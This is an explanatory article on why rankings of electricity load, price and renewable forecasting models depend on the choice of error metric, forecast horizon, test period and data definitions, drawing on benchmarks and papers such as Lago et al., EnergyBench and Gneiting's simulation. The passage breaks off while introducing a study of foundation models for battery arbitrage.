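# Why comparisons of electricity forecasting models are hard to interpret: error metrics, forecast horizon and dataset size

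## What a comparison of electricity forecasts involves

Electricity forecasting means predicting how much electricity people will use, what it will cost on wholesale markets, and how much wind and solar plants will produce. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of more than 2,400 papers in the field for 2025 alone. Many of these papers propose a new model and report that it makes smaller errors than older ones. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know what the models forecast, what data went into them, and how the authors used the errors to rank the models.

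*Individualized Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting Using Data-Driven Meta-Heuristic Method* reports hourly forecasts of electricity demand, which engineers call load, from two neural networks, WOA_LSTM and MetaREC_LSTM. The networks share a basic design but were tuned by different search procedures. On one day in the paper, the load ran from about 53 megawatts (MW) at four in the morning to about 90 MW at ten. At six in the morning the load was 60.13 MW. WOA_LSTM had forecast 57.24 MW and MetaREC_LSTM 58.21 MW, so MetaREC_LSTM was closer. At two in the morning WOA_LSTM was closer, missing by 0.43 MW while MetaREC_LSTM missed by 1.72 MW. The average size of the 24 misses, called the mean absolute error (MAE), was 1.08 MW for WOA_LSTM and 0.98 MW for MetaREC_LSTM. MetaREC_LSTM's MAE for the day was about 9% lower, even though WOA_LSTM was closer in ten of the 24 hours.

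That is only one day, and another day can go differently. In *Predictive models for short-term load forecasting in the UK’s electrical grid*, two standard machine-learning methods, Gaussian process regression and support vector regression, forecast British demand on two dates ten years apart. The score was the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each miss as a percentage of the true value before averaging. On 1 January 2010 the hourly Gaussian process model had the lower error, 3.05% against 3.29%. On 1 January 2020 support vector regression came out ahead, 3.32% against 3.62%. With half-hourly models the Gaussian process won on both dates. (The authors picked these as typical days, which is a little odd, since both are New Year's Day.)

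Different users need electricity forecasts for different purposes and horizons. A transmission system operator, which runs a high-voltage grid, has to keep generation equal to load at every moment. It uses day-ahead load forecasts to decide where to dispatch generators in each hour of the next day, as *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) explains. In France, according to *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), electricity suppliers mainly want day-ahead forecasts for trading, while the grid operator also needs forecasts from a few hours down to a few minutes ahead. Retailers set prices and hedge their purchases using forecasts of their customers' load. Forecasts of prices and of wind and solar output guide bids in the day-ahead market, the auction that closes around noon in much of Europe and sets prices for every period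 of the next day.

Load forecasts can also reach much further ahead. *Electricity load forecasting* (Nti, Teimeh and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, lists fuel purchasing and maintenance among the uses of forecasts from a week to a year ahead, and the construction of new plants among the uses of longer ones. The review uses "short-term" for forecasts from one hour to a week or a month ahead, while *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (Dumas and Cornélusse, 2019) uses it for one day to two weeks. Two papers on "short-term" forecasting may therefore be about quite different tasks, and the number of hours ahead is a better guide than the label.

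### Origins, horizons and tests

Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, run a daily test on European markets that shows what the basic terms mean. At 11:30 each morning, half an hour before the day-ahead auction closes, every model forecasts the price, load, wind output and solar output for each quarter-hour of the next day. The forecast origin is 11:30: the moment at which the model makes its forecast, and after which no new data may go in. For each quarter-hour the model returns one number, a point forecast. (A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values instead.)

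The lead time is the gap between the origin and one predicted period. Here it is twelve and a half hours for the quarter-hour that begins at midnight and just over 36 hours for the last one of the day. The horizon is the whole period that a forecast covers, here the 24 hours of the next day, or 96 values. Dumas and Cornélusse also distinguish the resolution of a forecast, which is the interval between its points, from how often the forecaster updates it. EnergyBench has a resolution of 15 minutes and one update a day.

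Building a forecasting model also takes data. In *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) built a neural network for Nord Pool, the Nordic power market. To choose its design, they first fitted candidate networks to prices from 1 January 2013 to 7 March 2016. This period is the training history, the past data used to estimate a model's parameters. They then compared the candidates on the 42 weeks up to 26 December 2016. Those weeks are validation data, which researchers leave out of the fitting and use to choose settings such as the number of neurons. The errors that the paper reports come from the test period, 27 December 2016 to 24 December 2018.

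Lago and colleagues refitted the model every day during the test, so Monday's price could help to forecast Wednesday's. This is fair because Monday's price is already public when the Wednesday forecast is made on Tuesday, and a company using the model would do the same. The test would be unfair if the model used, or the researcher tuned it on, a value that it had yet to forecast.

A test can also use one origin or many. Svetunkov (2025) contrasts the two in *Rolling Origin*, the documentation for a forecasting software package. In a fixed-origin test, the researcher splits the data once, forecasts the held-out part and measures the error. An outlier or a sudden shift in level just after the split may let a poor model beat a better one by luck. In a rolling-origin test, the researcher repeatedly moves the origin forward and makes a new forecast, then scores all the forecasts together.

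*How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026), a study of eight hourly load series, uses a typical set-up. Each window contains 42 days of validation data, a gap of 168 hours, and 42 days of test data. The gap ensures that no value from the validation stage falls inside the test. The forecast origin moves forward one hour at a time, which gives 840 origins in a complete window and 48,006 across the study. Day-ahead tests use one origin per day.

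### How the data differ

National load is the easiest series to forecast because it is smooth, repeats daily and weekly, and never comes near zero. These qualities fade as the group of customers shrinks. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, plotted a week of demand from an Irish smart-meter trial for groups ranging from 500 households down to one. The curves are fairly smooth above about 100 households and become irregular and spiky below that, since boiling a kettle barely changes the national total but is a large part of one household's demand.

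*Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (Hopf, Hartstang and Staake, 2023) pooled the results of 421 models from 59 studies. It estimated that mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is about 25 percentage points higher for individual households and buildings than for whole power systems. The paper notes that part of this gap may come from the metric itself, because a household often uses very little electricity, so a small error is a large percentage of its use.

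Prices behave differently again, and their behavior varies by market. In the data that Lago and colleagues collected, Nord Pool prices from 2013 to 2018 were always positive and seldom spiked. Belgian and French prices from 2011 to 2016 spiked often and sometimes fell to zero or below. German prices from 2012 to 2017 spiked less but were zero or negative more often than prices in any of the other markets. When a price is negative, sellers pay buyers to take the power. A metric that divides by the true value is undefined when the price is zero and can be very large when the price is near zero.

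Solar output is zero every night. Wind output can fall sharply within a day. On 8 October 2026, Belgian wind farms produced between 3.1 and 3.9 gigawatts (GW) until midday and about 1.1 GW by the evening, according to data from Genov and colleagues. Load follows daily and weekly cycles, so most of tomorrow's load can be predicted from past load. Past wind output is not comparably informative about tomorrow's wind, so wind forecasters depend on weather forecasts.

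A comparison also has to define the true value against which it measures forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes how grid operators publish measured load through ENTSO-E, the European network of transmission system operators, within an hour of the event, then publish a settled figure up to three months later, after re-metering. What counts as load can also differ. Genov and colleagues found that the Dutch load series on ENTSO-E leaves out demand met by local solar panels. At a sunny midday, the series was about 6 GW, while total consumption was about 17 GW. Two papers could therefore both report errors for "Dutch load" while forecasting quantities that differ by a factor of nearly three at such times.

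### The choices an evaluator makes

Once the target is clear, an evaluator has to choose a metric, a reference forecast, a horizon, the inputs, the training history and the test period. A reference forecast is a simple forecast, such as repeating last week's values, that the model is compared with. The table shows the choices two careful groups made.

| Choice | Lago and colleagues | Genov and colleagues |
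|---|---|---|
| Target | Hourly day-ahead prices in five markets | Quarter-hourly price, load, wind and solar in six zones |
| Metric | MAE relative to the reference, with four other metrics beside it | MAE relative to the reference, with RMSE beside it |
| Reference | Same hour one week earlier | Same quarter-hour one week earlier |
| Horizon | The next day | The next day |
| Inputs | Past prices, day of the week, two published forecasts per market | Public data available at 11:30, including three weather models |
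| Training history | 8 weeks to 4 years, depending on the model | 28 days for many models, two years for some |
| Test period | Two years, ending between 2016 and 2018 | 32 days in October and November 2026 |

Inputs are probably the easiest of these to overlook. *Adaptive Load Forecasting Methodology Based on Generalized Additive Model* forecasts load one hour ahead throughout 2013, using a rolling four-year training window. The design is sensible, but it uses the temperatures that actually occurred. In practice, a forecaster would have had only a temperature forecast, so the published error leaves out the effect of errors in that forecast.

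### Ranking inside a study and comparing across studies

Readers can use published errors to rank the models within a study, where every model was tested on the same days, with the same target and metric. Comparing errors from different papers to conclude that one model is better, or that the field has progressed, calls for more caution.

The table above shows how comparing scores across studies can mislead. Lago and colleagues and EnergyBench both divide a model's MAE by the MAE of last week's values over the same test period. The best single neural network of Lago and colleagues scored 0.395 on German prices in 2016 and 2017. The best single model on prices in EnergyBench scored 0.224, averaged over six zones and eighteen days in autumn 2026. Some of this gap of over 40% may be progress, but the markets, years, resolution and inputs also differ, and the two scores are not enough to tell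 how much each contributed. For example, when prices swing more from one week to the next, last week's values are a worse reference, so a model with the same MAE gets a lower ratio.

The choice of test days alone can change a model's score considerably. Without weather data, Timestral, one of the models in EnergyBench, had a relative error of 0.511 over eighteen days and 0.443 over the last nine of them. The model, metric, reference and zones were the same in both cases. For this reason, Genov and colleagues compare two models' errors only over days on which both ran.

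Rankings within a study avoid this problem, but they can still be unfair even though the models are tested on the same data. Researchers choose and tune the models they compare with their own, and Kleinebrahm and colleagues note that researchers do not always give those models as much care.

### What reviews of the literature have found

Lago and colleagues criticize both kinds of comparison in research on electricity prices. Studies use different datasets, software and error measures, so their results are very hard to compare with each other. Comparisons within studies reach contradictory conclusions about statistical and machine-learning models, because papers on advanced statistical methods tend to compare them only with simple machine-learning methods and find that the statistical methods perform better, while papers on new machine-learning methods tend to compare them only with simple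 statistical ones and find the opposite. Each finding may be true of the models in that paper.

Lago and colleagues then tested a strong version of each, a regression with 247 possible inputs and a neural network, on the same five markets. The best network had a lower MAE than the best regression in all five. This is better evidence than supporters of either method had offered, though it covers only two families of model and data up to 2018. Many of the papers they reviewed had tested models on a few weeks of data or less. According to *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026), most evidence on price forecasts from foundation models, which developers train in advance on many different series, also comes from short test periods.

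The best-known count of metrics is by Nti and colleagues, who analysed 67 papers on load forecasting. Root mean square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses, was the most common at 38%, followed by MAPE at 35%. Hopf and colleagues found MAPE in 77.2% of studies and a version of RMSE that adjusts for the size of the system in only 12.7%. These percentages fit 61 and 10 of the 79 papers that passed their first screening. The two counts may not conflict, because Nti and colleagues leave it unclear whether 35% is a share of papers or a share of all uses of metrics. If it is a share of uses, a paper that reports three metrics would count three times. The samples also differ, since Hopf and colleagues kept only forecasts up to a week ahead.

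Newer work has not settled on one metric either. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), MAPE is still the standard metric for load. Three live benchmarks now score energy forecasts as the real values arrive. TS-Arena uses MASE, which is a model's MAE divided by the MAE of a naive forecast on the training data. EnergyBench bases its rankings on MAE. Energy-Arena lets visitors sort the leaderboard by whichever metric they prefer.

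## How MAE, RMSE and MAPE can each name a different winner

MAE, RMSE and MAPE are the three metrics that researchers use most for point forecasts of electricity prices, according to Lago and colleagues. All of them start from the same list of misses and differ in what they do with it. With y for an actual value, f for the forecast of that value and n for the number of forecasts, the formulas are:

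MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − f|

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (y − f)² ]

MAPE = (100%/n) × Σ |y − f| / |y|

The sign Σ means a sum over all n forecasts. MAE and MAPE are the averages that the previous section described. RMSE squares each miss, averages the squares, and takes the square root to get back to the original units.

Suppose the price of electricity is €100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for three hours and €20 for a fourth. Model A misses by €10 every hour. Model B gets the three €100 hours exactly right and misses the €20 hour by €30. Model C misses each €100 hour by €15 and gets the €20 hour exactly right.

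| Model | Absolute errors (€) | MAE (€) | RMSE (€) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00% |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 30 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 37.50% |
| C | 15, 15, 15, 0 | 11.25 | 12.99 | 11.25% |

B has the lowest MAE, A the lowest RMSE and C the lowest MAPE. B also has the highest RMSE and MAPE of the three. B's single miss of €30 adds 900 to the sum of squares, while A's four misses together add 400. For MAPE, a euro of error in the €20 hour counts five times as much as a euro of error in a €100 hour, so C's correct forecast for the €20 hour greatly lowers its MAPE.

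Four hours are far too few for a test, but more data would not remove this disagreement. If the same pattern repeated every day for a year, all nine scores would stay the same.

### The best forecast depends on the metric

The three metrics also differ in which number a forecaster should submit. Nobody knows today what the price will be at one o'clock tomorrow, so a forecaster can only have a predictive distribution, which is a range of possible prices with a probability for each. A point forecast reduces that distribution to one number.

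Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's price has a 30% chance of being €20, a 40% chance of being €50, and a 30% chance of being €150. The mean of this distribution is €71 and the median is €50. The table shows her expected score for each of three forecasts.

| Forecast submitted | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| €71 (the mean) | €47.40 | €53.19 | 109% |
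| €50 (the median) | €39.00 | €57.18 | 65% |
| €20 | €51.00 | €73.69 | 50% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, and yet each row wins one column.

The median, €50, minimises the expected absolute error. Raising the forecast by €1 increases the error by €1 if the price turns out to be €20 or €50, which has a probability of 70%, and reduces it by €1 if the price is €150, which has a probability of 30%. The expected error therefore rises by €0.40, and by the same reasoning it also rises if the forecast is lowered. Under squared error, the effect of a small change in the forecast is proportional to its distance from the outcome, so the best forecast is the mean, where the probability-weighted distances to higher and lower prices are equal.

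A euro of error adds 5 percentage points when the price is €20 but only 0.67 when it is €150. If a forecaster gives €20 a probability of 30%, €50 a probability of 40% and €150 a probability of 30%, raising her forecast from €20 to €21 adds 5 points of error when the price is €20, or 1.5 points on average. It removes 2 points when the price is €50 and 0.67 when it is €150, together an average of 1.0 points. She therefore minimises her expected percentage error by forecasting €20, the lowest price she thinks possible.

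*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the general rule that the best forecast under MAPE is the median of a reweighted distribution. The new distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the rescaled probabilities are 60% for €20, 32% for €50 and 8% for €150, so the median is €20. Because the weights 1/y shift probability towards low outcomes, the best forecast under MAPE can never be above the ordinary median.

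Gneiting calls a metric "consistent" for a target, such as the mean, if reporting the target's true value gives an expected score at least as good as reporting any other number, whatever the distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. RMSE ranks models exactly as mean squared error does, since taking a square root doesn't change the order. A whole family of metrics is consistent for the mean, so naming the target narrows the choice of metric without settling it.

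These differences between the metrics matter less for some series than for others. If the predictive distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, as *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out, so the same forecast is best under both MAE and RMSE. MAPE behaves much like MAE when the actual values stay far from zero and do not vary much. On the day of load forecasts described in the previous section, load ranged from about 53 MW to about 90 MW, so a 1 MW miss at the low point counted about 1.7 times as much in the MAPE as a 1 MW miss at the peak. That distortion is mild compared with the one for prices, where the ratio can reach several hundred.

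### Why MAPE explodes near zero, and what the symmetric version fixes

Suppose a model is off by 5% in 23 hours of a day, but in the remaining hour it forecasts €5.50 when the price is €0.50. That €5 miss is 1,000% of the actual price, and it raises the day's MAPE from 5% to about 46%. At a price of €100, the same miss would be only 5%, and the day's MAPE would stay at 5%. Some studies report MAPE for prices anyway. *NSW-EPNews* (2025), a benchmark built on Australian electricity prices, includes MAPE among its four metrics but warns that it can be unstable or undefined when prices are close to zero, as occasionally happens in that market.

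MAPE also treats high and low forecasts differently. If the actual value is positive, a forecast that is too low, but not negative, can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. A model that forecasts zero every hour therefore has a MAPE of 100%, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that this beats any model whose MAPE is above 100%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* (Tofallis) finds that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those whose predictions are too low. It suggests using the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, which treats forecasting half and forecasting double as equally bad. This works for load but not for electricity prices, because prices can be zero or negative, which can leave the logarithm undefined.

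The usual repair is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which puts the forecast in the denominator as well:

sMAPE = (100%/n) × Σ 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

With sMAPE, no hour can contribute more than 200%, so a single cheap hour can't dominate the error for a whole test period. But sMAPE isn't fully symmetric. If the price is €100, a forecast of €90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of €110 scores 9.5%, so sMAPE penalises low forecasts slightly more than high ones, whereas MAPE favours low forecasts. An hour also scores the full 200% whenever the price and the forecast have opposite signs, even if the price was −€1 and the forecast was €1.

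Lago and colleagues object that sMAPE, like any metric based on percentage errors, has an undefined mean and an infinite variance. This can't be right for the formula above, which is the one they use, because its values always lie between 0 and 200% and so have a finite mean and variance.

*Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) defines sMAPE without the factor of 2, so its scores are half what the formula above would give. They can't be compared directly with the sMAPE scores from Lago and colleagues, even though the metrics have the same name.

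### Gneiting's three forecasters

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how badly a mismatch between forecast and metric can go. The forecast target was an invented asset value that changes every day. It is the square of a random number with a mean of zero, whose variance rises after big movements and falls after quiet spells. Most values are small and a few are very large.

Three forecasters each made 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts of a quantity whose long-run average is 1. The statistician knew the process that generated the data, including its current variance, and forecast the true mean for the next day. The optimist forecast 5 every day, and the pessimist forecast 0.05 every day.

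| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | Mean error as a multiple of the actual value (MAPE ÷ 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist, who had no information and always gave the same forecast, had a slightly lower MAE than the statistician and a MAPE about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Gneiting also tried a fourth metric, which divides each error by the forecast instead of the actual value, and the optimist scored best on it.

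Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who knew exactly what the statistician knew but adapted each forecast to the metric. For MAE, this forecaster submitted the median, which for this process is 0.455 times the mean, and scored 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. For MAPE, the same forecaster submitted 0.0000000001 and scored 100%, which was by far the best score even though the forecast was useless.

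The simulated values are far more skewed than most electricity data and very often fall close to zero, which inflates MAPE, so the result is best treated as an extreme case. Still, the statistician's MAE was 13% higher than it needed to be because the statistician submitted the mean instead of the median, which minimizes MAE. Papers on electricity forecasting often report improvements smaller than 13%.

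### Eight models, five markets and four verdicts

In the price study by Lago and colleagues, which used real data, the best neural network had a lower MAE than the best regression in every market, but the detailed results were more mixed.

The study compared eight models in each of five day-ahead markets: Nord Pool, Belgium, France, Germany, and the Illinois zone of PJM, an American market. Four were linear regressions that could each use the 247 inputs mentioned earlier. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The four regressions differed only in whether they were fitted to 56, 84, 1,092 or 1,456 days of past data.

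The other four models were neural networks trained to minimise absolute errors. Each was the best network from one of four runs of an automatic search for inputs and settings, with each run starting from a different random point. The table shows which of the eight models had the lowest error over the two test years (17,472 hours in each market).

| Market | MAE | sMAPE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
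| Nord Pool | Network 2 | Network 2 | Network 2 | Network 2 |
| PJM | Network 4 | Network 4 | Network 4 | Network 1 |
| Belgium | Network 3 | Network 3 | Network 2 | Regression, 1,456 days |
| France | Network 3 | Network 3 | Regression, 84 days | Regression, 1,456 days |
| Germany | Network 1 | Network 3 | Network 2 | Network 2 |

In France, a different model won on each metric. Network 3 had the lowest MAE, at €4.12 per MWh. The regression with 84 days of data had an 11% higher MAE, at €4.58, but the lowest RMSE, at €10.76 against €11.41 for network 3. The regression with 1,456 days of data had the lowest MAPE, at 14.90% against 15.13% for network 3.

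French prices spiked often in those years, and RMSE depends heavily on a few spikes. If the regression had been exactly right in one of the 17,472 hours and the network had missed by about €504, that hour alone would produce the whole difference in RMSE between the two models, but it would reduce the network's lead on MAE by only about 6%. So the RMSE ranking for France could depend on a handful of extreme hours, whereas the MAE ranking has to reflect most of the two years. This is not necessarily an argument against RMSE, since the extreme hours may be the ones a particular user cares about.

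In both France and Belgium, the regression with 1,456 days of data had the lowest MAPE of the eight models but the highest sMAPE, even though both metrics are meant to measure percentage error.

In Germany, where zero and negative prices were most common, MAPE ranged from 83% for the best model to 133% for the worst, while sMAPE for the same eight models ranged from 14.7% to 17.2%. The models' errors in Germany were smaller than in France or Belgium, both in euros and relative to the reference forecast, so MAPE alone could mislead a reader about how well German prices can be forecast.

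Lago and colleagues conclude that MAPE is unreliable and that MAE and sMAPE agree on the best model in every case. The second claim is nearly right, but in Germany network 1 had the lower MAE (€3.601 against €3.605 for network 3), while network 3 had the lower sMAPE (14.74% against 14.84%). A 0.1% difference in MAE between two networks from the same search procedure has no practical meaning, so the exception barely weakens the claim for this study.

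Hornek and colleagues tested 26 models on day-ahead prices from 2024 in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. Among the foundation models, Chronos-Bolt did well on MAE and RMSE, while Time-MoE did better on sMAPE. The split was even clearer between two of the simplest forecasts, one that repeats yesterday's 24 prices and one that uses the last known price for all 24 hours of the next day. Repeating yesterday's prices was better on MAE and RMSE, as expected for a series with a strong daily cycle, but the flat forecast was better on sMAPE. Hornek and colleagues attribute this to sMAPE's sensitivity to scale and advise choosing a metric that suits the purpose of the forecast.

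The five-market study also calls its RMSE results "qualitatively the same" as its MAE results, but in two of the markets the metrics give different winners. The average of the four neural networks' forecasts had a lower MAE than the average of the four regressions' forecasts in every market. In Belgium and France, however, the regressions' average had the lower RMSE, by 1% and 9%.

### How much of a ranking comes from the summary a model issues

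A point forecast summarises a distribution of possible outcomes in a single number. The best summary depends on the metric, and is the mean for RMSE and the median for MAE. Models trained to minimise different error measures report different summaries. If this theory holds, a ranking depends partly on how well each model predicts the distribution and partly on which summary it reports, which is a reason not to take any single ranking at face value.

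A point forecast summarises a distribution, and the best summary depends on the metric, with the median minimising expected MAE and the mean minimising expected RMSE. This has little effect on the comparison of MAE and RMSE when the distribution is close to symmetric. Genov and colleagues examined which summaries the models in EnergyBench output. Most of the foundation models, including Chronos, Moirai and Timestral, output the median of their predicted distribution. TimesFM outputs a mean. The regressions and the LightGBM models (which combine many decision trees) also output means, because they are trained on squared errors. Genov and colleagues acknowledge that their main ranking uses MAE and therefore favours the models that output medians.

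The benchmark's results allow a rough check of how large this effect is. A LightGBM model trained on two years of data forecasts means, while the foundation model t0-gamma forecasts medians. Both entered the benchmark on 16 October 2026 and were scored in 390 races, each covering one series on one day. With weather data, t0-gamma's MAE relative to the reference was 0.275 and LightGBM's was 0.293, about 7% higher. On RMSE the two scored 0.311 and 0.314, a difference of 1%. As expected, most of the gap disappears under RMSE, which favours forecasts of the mean, although some of the change could come from how the two models handle extreme hours.

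Extreme hours can reverse a ranking by themselves. Moirai 2 and Sundial, two other foundation models in the benchmark, both issue medians and ran in 525 races without weather data. Moirai 2 had the lower MAE, 0.604 against 0.622, but Sundial had the lower RMSE, 0.635 against 0.643. Since both models issue medians, the disagreement must have another source, such as the size of their worst misses.

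A mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation metric can also favour a paper's own model. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that rank models by MAE after training only the proposed method on absolute errors and all its competitors on squared errors. The five-market price study has a mild version of this problem, since it trained its networks on absolute errors and its regressions on squared errors, and its main metric is MAE. Lago and colleagues reply that fast algorithms for LASSO need squared errors, and that a regression fitted to the median would take much longer to compute and improve MAE little. They give no figures for that improvement.

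Another detail of the study suggests that the handicap was small. The study fitted the regressions to the inverse hyperbolic sine of the prices, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large values and so compresses spikes. A model that forecasts the mean on this scale and converts the result back to euros no longer forecasts the mean price. Its forecast usually falls below the mean and closer to the median when high prices skew the distribution. The regressions may therefore have been closer to what MAE favours than "trained on squared errors" implies.

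Researchers also disagree about which summary of the price to forecast, such as its mean or median. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) uses RMSE as its main metric, with MAE as a supplement, on the grounds that people in markets usually care about the expected value, or mean. Lago and colleagues prefer MAE because they expect a user's costs to grow in proportion to the error. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) uses the median of each predicted distribution as its point forecast and reports both MAE and RMSE, though it notes that RMSE suits forecasts of the mean. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2023), a guide for actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer recommend first deciding from the forecast's purpose whether it should be a mean, a median or something else, and then choosing a metric consistent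 with that target.

### The reply that metrics mostly agree

Many forecasters think this concern is overblown. *Forecasting and loss functions*, an early paper on forecasting competitions, argued that matching the training measure to the scoring measure is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes. It also said there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare.

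*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas and colleagues, 2022) compared the common metrics in a large empirical test, using the average rank that each method achieved under each metric. It found only small discrepancies between the metrics, especially between those of the same type. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the study also showed that many different metrics agree on the consistently best methods when the sample is large, and that training on one metric and scoring on another made an insignificant difference to accuracy.

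This is good evidence about what usually happens across a large collection of series, but it doesn't show that a large sample brings the metrics into agreement on any one series. Gneiting's simulation had 100,000 forecasts, and the pessimist still came first on MAE and MAPE. More data remove the disagreements that come from chance, but make those that come from a skewed distribution and a mismatch between forecast and metric more certain. Koutsandreas and colleagues found that these lasting disagreements were small in the data they studied, at least after averaging over many series. Averaging ranks also hides a good deal, because an extreme MAPE on one series can change a method's rank on that series but cannot dominate the average.

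Electricity studies often compare a few closely matched models on one to six markets. In some of these studies, the metrics still agree on the winner. In Nord Pool, where prices were positive and spikes were rare, network 2 beat the next model by 5% on MAE and also won on every other metric. EnergyBench's best entry, an average of several models that use weather data, leads on both MAE and RMSE. The choice of metric is unlikely to change the winner when one method is clearly better and the series stays well away from zero. It can easily change the winner when the leading models are within a few percent of each other, when prices spike, or when the metric is MAPE and some values are near zero.

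Hewamalage and colleagues report the forecaster Stephan Kolassa's argument that anyone who wants to use several metrics should submit a separate forecast for each. This is easy with a model that predicts a whole distribution, since it provides both the mean and the median. Hewamalage and colleagues answer that some users need one forecast that performs reasonably under every metric. For such a user, a model that comes second on all three metrics may be a better choice than one that comes first on MAE and last on RMSE.

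## Whether a lower error means a more useful forecast

One way to choose between metrics is to consider how much money forecast errors cost the user. If a metric rises and falls with that cost, the model with the lowest error also saves the user the most money.

Lago and colleagues use this argument to defend MAE for price forecasts. They say that in most electricity trading, profits and costs depend linearly on prices and on forecast errors. A company that commits to buying 1 MWh at an expected €60 is €10 worse off than planned if it pays €70, and €20 worse off if it pays €80. RMSE gives one €20 miss the same weight as four €10 misses, although the €20 miss costs only as much as two of them.

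A lower error means a more useful forecast if each unit of error does the same harm regardless of the error's size, direction or timing. In electricity forecasting, the harm often depends on at least one of these.

### Large misses and misses in the costly direction

Grid operators keep spare generating capacity, called reserve, to cover forecast errors. Suppose one load forecast misses by 100 MW every hour, and another misses by 50 MW in 99% of hours and by 1,500 MW in the other 1%. The second has the lower MAE, 64.5 MW against 100 MW, but an operator that relied on it would need far more reserve. Its RMSE is higher, at 158 MW against 100 MW. Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance*, say that the expected maximum error matters most to a system operator, not the mean error. RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does,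 but it is still an average.

An electricity retailer pays for the imbalance of its whole portfolio, and any single forecast covers only part of it. Even if the cost is linear in the total error, it can be nearly quadratic in the error of one forecast. If the errors of the parts are independent, their variances add. Suppose the rest of the portfolio has an error with a standard deviation of 3 MW. Adding a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 1 MW raises the total to 3.16 MW, and adding one of 2 MW raises it to 3.61 MW, so doubling the forecast's error almost quadruples the increase in the total.

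Koponen and colleagues simulated 200 random error sequences over four years of Nordic balancing prices. The average cost followed this curve, which they take as support for RMSE. The cost varied a lot between individual sequences, though, because most of it came from a few price peaks. Neither RMSE nor MAE gives extra weight to the hours when prices peak.

The direction of an error matters too. If a network company forecasts too little load at the peak, it doesn't act in time to prevent an overload, and its cables and transformers heat up and age faster. Energy losses also rise steeply with load. In British data that Koponen and colleagues cite, cutting demand by 1 MWh reduced transmission losses by 0.11 MWh at peak load but by only 0.024 MWh when the system was at 60% of peak load.

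MAE and RMSE both penalise a forecast that is 10 MW too low as much as one that is 10 MW too high. If each megawatt of under-forecasting costs €3 and each megawatt of over-forecasting costs €1, raising the forecast by 1 MW saves €3 when the load turns out higher and costs €1 when it turns out lower. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected cost until the chance of a higher load has fallen to 25%. The best forecast is the 75th percentile of the possible loads, not the mean or the median, and the matching metric gives under-forecasts three times the weight of over-forecasts. MAPE would be a particularly bad choice here because it favours low forecasts and gives less weight to misses at the peak.

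### Battery trading and the shape of the day

A battery owner buys electricity in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones. Suppose the prices in four successive hours are €40, €45, €90 and €100 per MWh. One model forecasts €60, €65, €110 and €120. Its MAE is €20 because every forecast is €20 too high, but its lowest and highest forecasts are in the right hours. The owner buys at €40, sells at €100 and makes €60 per MWh before losses and running costs. Another model forecasts €46, €44, €98 and €96. Its MAE is €4.75, but the owner buys at €45, sells at €90 and makes €45 per MWh before the same costs.

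In *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) tested how often this matters. They produced 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices for 2020 to 2024, using variants of three types of model, and simulated the profits of two batteries, one that could charge fully in an hour and one that needed three hours. They measured how well each metric's ranking of the forecasts matched the ranking by profit, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

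| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Correlation between forecast and actual prices within each day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price gap between the chosen and the best hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The last measure is nearly a profit calculation itself, so its high score is unsurprising. The daily correlation is more informative because it uses only the order of the 24 prices. But its agreement with the one-hour battery's profit fell to 0.26 in the final year of the test.

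In 2024, using the best of the 192 forecasts earned €102.57 per MWh traded, and using the worst earned €83.38. A trader who knew every price in advance would have earned €109.05.

### Foundation models and battery profits

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* reports both errors and profits for a more varied set of models. It covers day-ahead prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. It compares nine foundation models, used without further training, with two models built for electricity prices. One is a LASSO-type regression, and the other, DDNN-JSU, is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution for each hour.

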